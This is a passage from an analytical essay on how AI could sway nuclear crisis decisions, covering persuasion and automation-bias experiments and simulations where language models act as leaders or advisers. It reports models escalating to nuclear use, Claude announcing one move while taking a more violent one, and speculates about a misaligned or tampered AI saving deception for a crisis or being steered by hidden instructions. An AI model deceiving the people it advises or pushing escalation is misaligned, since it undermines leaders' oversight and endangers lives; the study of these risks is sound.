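Slovic and colleagues emphasise the rise from 27.6 to 40 per cent, but some of it is unsurprising, since a person could consistently accept 100,000 deaths and reject 2 million. The gap between the two groups' final figures is better evidence of framing. Both groups now had identical options, and the strike they saw first had been chosen at random, yet support was 7.8 points higher among those who had started with the larger one. Several participants described the smaller strike as a bargain or the lesser evil. An adviser who wanted approval for a limited nuclear strike might therefore gain support by presenting a much worse one first. Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could manipulate leaders in this way, perhaps without meaning to.

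Seeing both strikes side by side also led 59 people who had first chosen a strike to switch to the ground war. Personal attitudes made a larger difference than the order of the options. People with the most punitive views, on matters such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as people with the least punitive views. A particular president's character could therefore easily outweigh any framing.

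McNamara's blockade proposal had steered Kennedy away from bombing, but adding a less destructive nuclear option in the survey made people more likely to choose nuclear use. This supports the authors' recommendation that any list of nuclear options should also include a serious non-nuclear one. A leader who receives a list from an AI would also need to know which options the AI had left out.

### From survey volunteers to leaders

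Leaders and their advisers should be harder to persuade than survey volunteers, because they know more and have firmer views. The evidence for this is indirect. In the 2026 experiments, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures measure the AI's advantage over human persuaders rather than its full effect, and intelligence analysts may respond differently from well-informed voters. The small shifts in opinion about Trump and Harris also suggest that AI would struggle to change a president's long-held beliefs about an enemy's character.

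A crisis also raises questions on which a leader has no settled opinion. Kennedy, for example, relied on specialists to estimate how many missiles an air strike would destroy. An AI would probably have the most influence on technical questions like this, where a leader is more like the Massachusetts voters who had not thought much about psychedelics.

Rival advisers offer more protection, at least in principle. Nobody argued the other side in the chatbot experiments, whereas Kennedy heard objections to almost every proposal. An AI would also lose much of its advantage in a meeting, because people can take in speech only so fast. An AI that wrote at human speed did no better than the coached debaters. In written staff work, however, an AI could answer every objection within seconds, and a human opponent would struggle to keep up. The protection would be weaker still if the rival advisers had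 all prepared with the same AI.

The typical conversation in the 2026 political experiments took 14 minutes, which is too long for the shortest crises, but a confrontation lasting days would leave time for many such conversations. It is far from certain that beliefs about an imminent attack would move as easily as opinions on British politics. If they did, a shift of 13 points would take a leader who put the chance of attack at 0.5 past the threshold model's threshold of 0.6, and the leader would strike instead of waiting.

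Leaders and analysts may also use the same system for years, and repetition could make up for fading. Imagine that an analyst discusses a rival state with an AI once a month. Each conversation adds 10 points to the analyst's belief that the rival is hostile, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives to the next month, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up. If S is the shift just after a conversation, it settles where

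S = 10 + 0.4 × S, so S = 10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 16.7 points.

The shift would have fallen to about 6.7 points just before the next conversation, but it would never disappear while the conversations continued. The real figure could be much lower if people tired of the same arguments or grew suspicious, as the quiz takers did with Claude. But their suspicion depended on recognising wrong answers quickly, and American analysts were wrong about Iraq's weapons for years before anyone could prove it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

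The most valuable experiment still to be done would therefore combine long exposure with rival advice and test people who write or use threat estimates. Researchers could ask serving or retired analysts and officers to follow a fictional country for several months with an AI assistant. Half would have an accurate assistant, and half one that slightly overstated the country's hostility. In each group, some would also work with a human adviser who had read the original reports. Everyone would take part in a simulated crisis, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend what to do. Because the country was fictional, the researchers would know the truth about it, and the slant could not affect real estimates.

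Such a trial would need many participants, and suitable people are scarce. If participants' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 100 people with each kind of assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point slant in their beliefs. For a 5-point slant, they would need about 390. A government might manage the smaller trial, but it could easily miss a 5-point slant, which is enough to move a leader's estimate from 0.57 to 0.62, past the threshold for striking first.

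## Experiments on whether people follow AI advice in a crisis

An AI can influence a leader without making an argument. Many decision-support systems show only a number or a recommended action, which the user accepts or ignores. Users sometimes accept bad advice (automation bias) or reject correct advice (algorithm aversion).

Trusting computers too much or too little is dangerous in a nuclear crisis. A leader who distrusts computers will ignore a false alarm, but may also ignore a correct report that the enemy's missiles are still in storage.

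| AI's assessment | Leader follows it | Leader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly predicts an attack | May strike a country that was not attacking | Waits, correctly |
| Correctly predicts no attack | Waits, correctly | May strike out of mistaken fear |
| Correctly predicts an attack | Can disperse forces or strike first | Has no forces ready |
| Wrongly predicts no attack | Has no forces ready | May raise the alert in time |

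### A simulated crisis with North Korea

The most direct test of automation bias in nuclear decisions comes from an undergraduate thesis, in which 113 people judged five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in communications. Participants had a minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

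One group worked from the indicators alone. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the author controlled its content. The assessment used the same 25 indicators, so it relied on no extra information. It was reliable in all four practice crises for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once by reporting a very high risk in a calm situation.

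In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The numbers in the last column below are calculated from the percentages and the total of 113 people.

| Group | Launched a strike | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliable four times | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI failed once in practice | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

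The AI seems to have influenced decisions by changing p, the leader's estimate of the chance of attack in the threshold model. People whose AI had always been reliable gave higher estimates. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once their own estimate passed about 61 per cent. The AI's estimate of 67 per cent was just above that, so anyone who adopted it had a reason to launch.

The evidence is thin, because the main result rests on 11 people. The gap between the group with a reliable AI and the group without one was 22.6 percentage points, but with groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 points. The participants were 27 years old on average, 68 per cent had no significant relevant expertise, and only 9 per cent had ties to the military. Three people without AI started a nuclear war even though the evidence was not alarming, which suggests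 some participants treated the exercise as a game.

The thesis also did not test a group that received the same warning from a human adviser. People might have followed a trusted general just as readily, in which case the result would show deference to any adviser with a good record. AI could still mislead leaders in this way, but rules aimed only at AI would not address the same risk from human advisers.

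### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared human and AI advisers in *What is Human in Judgment*, though on a simpler task. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age who had attended university, taken from a 2022 public survey in nine countries.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer after they had given theirs, and they could then change it. The researchers chose at random who gave the advice, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as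 extensively tested or still in testing.

Cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public in both sets of figures that Kahn and colleagues report. Their summary tables give switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, while their main comparison gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent.

Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference. In the main comparison, cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, and the public switched in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Testing mattered more to cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public barely distinguished between the two. The "well tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were trusting a label. Kahn and colleagues see this trust as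 a sign of good judgement, and in real life it would be. But an official who introduced an AI to the president as thoroughly tested could win it the same trust, whether or not the tests had covered anything like the crisis at hand.

To measure the two errors, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture:

| Error | Cadets (516 rounds) | Public (1,592 rounds) |
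|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The second conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If it does, people who were already right are counted as having rejected correct advice. The evidence for this is that the public did 3,510 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, or about 1,580 rounds, which is almost exactly the number in the table. The researchers also note that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The true rate of algorithm aversion is probably much lower than 44 or 45 per cent.

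The result on automation bias is stronger. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that in easier rounds, cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

It is less certain why the cadets did better. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public had scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The cadets therefore needed less help, but they still did better after the results were adjusted for practice scores. They also took the test three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI. Military training is a plausible explanation, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it.

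### Officers who distrust the machine

Soldiers can also be warier of a machine than of a colleague. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The researchers found no automation bias.

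More detailed information removed the gap between human and AI advice. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, this encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. The details are useful if they help people spot mistakes, but a misaligned AI, or one that someone had tampered with, could supply details too. If officers trust any recommendation that comes with a few plausible reasons, explanations will increase their trust in a misleading system as much as in an honest one.

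The rules of an armed force can also override its members' doubts. Early reports from Gaza described Israeli officers approving an AI's targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the way the system was used reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. They also warn that standing procedures requiring soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies may cause harm even if no individual is biased. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, observes that organisations can use the same technology differently because their doctrine and training differ.

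The officers closest to advising a president answered a survey, which did not test their behaviour. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services will draw generals and admirals, how far they would trust AI in a fictional war. He varied nine features of the technology and its effects, and scored trust from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, and 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 when the AI caused the most civilian deaths, and international regulation raised it by about 0.1.

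One officer in Lushenko's survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but it is hard to know how he would respond to a warning in the middle of the night. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a new technology that the army used in battle, not an estimate of an enemy's intentions.

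The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, ran an exercise that was closer to a president's meeting. In its scenario, China blockaded Taiwan, and a group of experts on technology and the region had a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) reports that the experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. The AI therefore slowed them down, although its supporters often promise faster decisions.

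Delay could give an enemy the initiative, but it could also stop a leader from acting on a false alarm. The workshop can't show which is more likely, because the participants were not leaders and faced no incoming missiles. They also saw that people might become less willing to speak up with the AI present, instead of asking more questions. One compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table; an analyst might hesitate to contradict either.

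People may also react differently to an AI that advises than to one that decides. Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. According to a summary by the Wilder School, where he teaches, participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI had authority to act by itself. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as they would have without it. The caution in the Taiwan workshop may therefore fade once an AI becomes an ordinary part of staff work.

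### A correct machine on the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The official investigation found that the crew misread data from Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, and thought a fighter was descending towards them (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine.

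The example is more complicated than that. The captain asked about the aircraft by its computer-generated track number, 4474, but according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer had by then given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American navy jet. He was correctly told that 4474 was descending, but that was the navy jet. The answer also came late. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the captain already had permission to fire and fired 20 to 30 seconds after the answer. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, draws the opposite lesson, that the crew trusted Aegis too much.

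The ship had correct data, but its frightened crew did not use it. It is harder to say whether they distrusted the computer or were confused by it. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that earlier decisions about how to develop the software also contributed. A leader could make the same kind of mistake with a correct AI assessment if it answered a slightly different question from the one he asked.

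### Why a good record can make the next error worse

People check a machine less when it has always been right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and it feels pointless after months of finding nothing wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

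A more accurate system can be almost as dangerous as the one it replaces. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of every 100 assessments, and wary staff catch eight of those errors, so two reach the leader. An improved version is wrong in only 2 of every 100, but the staff have grown used to it and catch only a tenth of its errors. On average, 1.8 errors per 100 assessments now reach the leader, who is more likely to believe them.

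The record may also come from the wrong kind of case. A system might be right about a thousand routine troop movements and still be untested on an imminent nuclear attack, where an honest error is most likely. An enemy who had tampered with the system would have good reason to leave its routine answers alone, and a misaligned AI could also save its deception for a crisis. Participants in the North Korea experiment saw four good answers followed by a bad one, the same pattern such a deception would produce.

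Seeing a failure in training may help because it makes failure believable. In that experiment, launches returned to roughly the level of the group without AI after a single false alarm in practice. Ordinary use won't reliably provide this experience, so trainers would have to include failures deliberately. If a system errs once in 100 assessments, a new user has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no error in the first hundred.

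People may also overreact to a single failure. The participants who had seen the AI fail gave estimates of the chance of attack that did not differ significantly from those of people who had no AI, so they seem to have stopped listening to it. Ignoring the AI was right in the fifth crisis, because its assessment went against the evidence, but nobody tested how these participants would have responded to a justified warning. Someone using simple statistics would have trusted the AI only somewhat less after the failure. A person who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the AI's chance of being right next time at 5/6 after four successes and 4/6 after three successes and a failure.

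The practice failure also exaggerated a risk, as the final one did. Training on false alarms might not prepare people for an AI that falsely reassures them, or one that biases every estimate by a few points. A better programme would mix different failures with difficult correct warnings, and score trainees on both. An officer who follows 80 per cent of good advice and 20 per cent of bad advice has learned far more about when to trust the AI than one who follows 90 per cent of the good and 80 per cent of the bad, despite rejecting more correct warnings.

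### From test subjects to heads of government

Experts working on their own subject are harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies that looked for automation bias. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers with no knowledge of the task and no stake in it. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker among experts doing realistic versions of their own work, and four studies of such experts found none.

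This is more reassuring about radar officers and missile analysts than about presidents. Heads of government have every reason to care about the answer, but they are usually not experts in radar tracks or satellite images. They may resemble the untrained public in the aircraft task, who could hardly tell the planes apart in practice and followed bad advice twice as often as the cadets. According to the survey, automation bias may also be stronger when people have to make difficult predictions, and it is extremely difficult to predict whether an enemy is about to attack.

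None of these experiments reproduced a president's responsibility. A person who clicks a button to launch a fictional strike knows that nobody will die. With real lives at stake, leaders might check the AI's advice more carefully, or they might be so frightened and short of time that they check it less. Either could happen, according to the thesis. Real users might also have years of good experience with an AI, whereas the participants had four practice crises. In a real crisis, users could also face thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to read in time.

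Leaders also bring strong opinions to a crisis, whereas people identifying an aircraft in a picture have no prior opinion about whether it is friendly. In the nuclear workshop run by Pogrebna and Paul, people trusted AI mainly when it agreed with them. One participant said that "the AI gave us confidence", while others complained that they did not know what it was optimising for. The same leader could therefore show automation bias towards a warning that fits his fears and algorithm aversion towards one that does not, and an average rate for each error would hide this.

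Most importantly, the participants knew when their advice came from a machine, whereas a president will usually hear from people. The caution that Israeli personnel showed towards AI depended on the label, and AI-written text can lose its label before it reaches a briefing. A president who would never trust a computer's report of an attack might still trust a general's, without knowing that an AI's assessment had convinced the general.

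## What AI models do in simulated nuclear crises

If an AI's assessment can convince a general, the AI's tendencies in what it recommends matter. Even without tampering or a hidden aim, a model might favour threats over concessions because of the text it learned from or the way its developers trained it. Such a bias would reach every leader whose staff used the model. Since 2024, researchers have looked for these biases by having AI models play or advise national leaders in simulated crises.

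### The first simulations

Rivera and colleagues began this work in 2024 with a game that Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. A single AI model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, and the countries chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All of them escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and none calmed the situation over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most. That suggests this training makes models less aggressive, though one model is weak evidence.

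Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in this game could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' responses changed with details of the scenario. But the game had no nuclear options, and neither of the two large nuclear studies of 2026 included human players.

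### A nuclear tournament between three models

The best-known simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

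One country, Alpha, had better technology and more warheads, and the other, Beta, had the larger army. Payne drew loosely on the early Cold War, and the leaders resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev. President Alpha was young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak, and Premier Beta was unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

Every turn had three stages. In the reflection stage, the model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty. In the forecast stage, it predicted the opponent's next move. In the decision stage, it announced what it intended to do (the signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (the action). Both sides moved at the same time.

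The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score, which the models could not see:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Threat to destroy major cities | 850 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

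The side whose action had the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points ended the game.

In 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21), at least one side reached a score of 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached 850. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. After actions scoring 450 or more, opponents de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 per cent by another. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

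The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often a nuclear weapon exploded. It appears to count every action scoring 450 or more, and two of those actions, scored 850 and 950, are threats. Payne writes that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a few of the 20 games may have had no nuclear strike.

A rare choice also becomes likely over a long game. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that no model chose actions scoring 450 or more in over 11 per cent of its moves. An average game had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching 450, the share of games in which at least one did so would be

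1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96 per cent.

The moves were not actually independent, but the calculation shows how both figures can result from the same behaviour. For a leader, it would matter a great deal whether staff consulted an AI once or every few hours for a week.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one, when Gemini did so on the fourth turn. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident turned it into an attack on cities. Payne had added these random accidents, which replaced some nuclear-level actions with others up to three steps higher. The critique's objection is that accidents could only raise the level of violence and that the published totals include the accidental escalations. This is a fair complaint about the totals, but the accidents do not explain why no model ever conceded anything.

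### Saying one thing and doing another

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more violent actions went further than it had announced. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened to destroy cities. Payne sees this pattern as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

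Payne's measure of honesty probably accounts for some of the contrast. An action counted as a match if it scored within 50 points of the signal. Limited sanctions score 20, and artillery fire with limited air strikes scores 60, so a model that announced the first and ordered the second would have counted as honest. Neighbouring nuclear options are usually 100 or more points apart, so almost any difference at that level counted as a mismatch.

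According to the paper's appendix, an opponent saw each signal only after both sides had moved, so a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not fool the opponent on the same turn. Payne did not tell the models to deceive, but he asked for a public signal and a private action separately, which makes bluffing an obvious tactic. The results are good evidence that these models could plan a deception against an opponent in a game. Whether an AI would mislead the leader it was supposed to be helping is a separate question, which depends on whether it has hidden aims.

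### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game:

| GPT-5.2 | No early deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
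| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

In one game the two countries were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever led after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios, and some of the deadline scenarios were far more alarming. In one, he told both players that the enemy might launch within hours and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Under the threshold model, any player who believed this briefing had a reason to strike.

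The mineral race is better evidence for the effect of deadlines, because its briefing did not mention an imminent attack. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. Those rounds support his view, although he gives no figures for them.

A model could question the alarming briefing. In one first-strike game, Claude wrote that its intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and warned that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Its first move was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. A human adviser could hardly have given a better first answer, although Claude later escalated and won.

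Real crises have deadlines too. In 1962 McNamara wanted any air strike to come before the Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have had little warning of how it behaved under one.

Models also misjudged their opponents near deadlines. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat suggested its resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would fight with conventional forces on what turned out to be the final turn, but GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes. These forecasts would have wrongly reassured a leader, a danger that is easy to overlook when most people worry about AI that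 recommends force.

### Did the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules gave a model that played to win good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. The more violent side gained territory, so a model that made a concession would normally lose territory, however sensible the concession might be in real life. Nuclear strikes destroyed military forces, but territory usually decided the winner, and civilian deaths did not affect the score.

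The descriptions of the leaders may also have influenced how the models behaved. Gemini wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability" was a tool, but Payne had told every model playing Premier Beta that the premier was unpredictable. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is good evidence that the descriptions don't explain the differences between the models, but weaker evidence that they don't explain what the models had in common, since all the scenarios came from the same designer.

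A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that escalation comes from the rules of the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

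They ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Other analysts blame the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about crises that ended quietly. League and Dawson propose to test their explanation with a few hundred games using one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a list. The experiment would be cheap and more useful than another tournament with the same rules.

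Even if the rules turn out to be the cause, that should not greatly reassure governments, because officials could also give an AI a goal and a deadline in a real crisis. Leaders set goals for their staff, and an official might ask an AI how to force an enemy out of a disputed province by Friday.

### Asking a model for advice

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organisation, and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing AI as an adviser. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, has 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, the model recommends one of five courses of action to a nuclear-armed country: no escalation, a conventional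 threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

The researchers varied which country was deciding and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers recommending either threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both developed in China.

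The same model often gave different answers to an identical question:

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

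These figures are shares of the escalation questions. The inconsistency would make it easy for an aide to repeat a question until the model gave the desired advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers to a question. An aide who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one such answer, and could show the president only that one. Nobody would have tampered with the AI, and the president could not know about the other four answers. But a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini was both the most consistent and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

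On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when deciding for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, because Pakistan, for example, threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war. But analysts might ask a model to play an enemy's leader to predict what that leader will do. If the model exaggerates North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, it will raise their estimates of the threat.

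Extra sentences had smaller effects. When the researchers wrote that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2's by 4.2 and GLM's by 4.1. The other five models' rates did not change significantly.

A model that was cautious about escalation could still be hawkish on other subjects. Claude had one of the lower rates of nuclear threats, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini advised against it about 70 per cent of the time. However, every model almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them. A government could therefore learn little from a crisis test alone about the advice it would get in calmer years, when most questions are about treaties and arsenals.

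Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and the results look very different. It reached 450 or more in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. One reason is that a game gives a model many chances to escalate, while the benchmark counts single answers. GPT-5.2 also played a country's leader in the tournament but was an adviser in the benchmark, which had no territory to win. The scenarios differed too, so the two studies can't show how much each of these reasons matters.

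The benchmark simplifies real advice, since officials rarely ask for one choice out of five. On a sample of questions, the researchers let models reject all the options. The models did so in 19 per cent of answers on escalation, usually to combine options or attach conditions to them. A real adviser could also ask for more information before answering.

### Fifty words that calm a model

Users can change a model's recommendations without technical skill. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model, to repeat part of the game by Rivera and colleagues. They scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran ten games with each setting.

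They first lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. They then put the temperature back to 1 and told the model to write down ways to reduce tension before it acted. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the score from 6.37 to 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent. A summary of research on escalation, also about 50 words long, cut it by only 8 per cent.

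Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion because it comes from one small model in one game that began in peacetime. The score also treats less escalation as better, but a leader sometimes needs to hear that a threat is real and that forces should disperse. A lower temperature makes answers more predictable, but they can still be wrong.

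If 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, other words can presumably increase it. Someone who tampered with an AI system's standing instructions would not need to retrain the model or alter any intelligence data, and the people who read its answers usually cannot see those instructions.

### Compared with whom?

Without human answers to compare against, it is hard to tell whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of crises is more reckless than the people it would advise. Jensen and colleagues did not collect such answers, partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a great many respondents, but they list this as future work. Payne points out that no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, while the models he tested used them routinely. But leaders have faced few severe nuclear crises, and Payne accepts that the record may be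 too short to show how firmly people would hold back under enough pressure.

The survey by Slovic and colleagues showed that people can also be quick to use nuclear weapons in imaginary wars. League and Dawson note that war games push players towards action. The fairest test would give serving officers and AI models the same briefings, rules and deadline, and ask each group for both advice and moves. Until someone runs it, the main evidence that AI is more warlike than people is the non-nuclear game by Lamparth and colleagues.

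### Would simulations help leaders?

Some researchers want to use such simulations to prepare leaders for a crisis. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay says he thinks they are useful for "mapping pathways" rather than predicting outcomes. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then ran hundreds of versions of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose the war in the region, well before its survival was at risk. Their use was mostly limited and rarely brought a clear victory.

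Keay reached similar conclusions through exercises with people, and he counts this as support for the simulations. That support is weaker because he had given the model lessons from war games, so the two methods may share the same assumptions. But planners who have considered only all-out nuclear war could still learn from a simulation of a limited one. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, likewise wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how wars escalate, though he opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions.

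Holmes and Wheeler hope AI could help leaders understand their enemies. They argue, in an article summarised in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, that AI offers an unemotional view and can help work out an opponent's several motives, while people still make the decision. Llewellyn Thompson gave Kennedy this kind of help when he explained what Khrushchev needed in order to retreat. Few governments have such an adviser for every rival, and a frightened leader might find it useful to ask an AI how his own alert looks to the other side.

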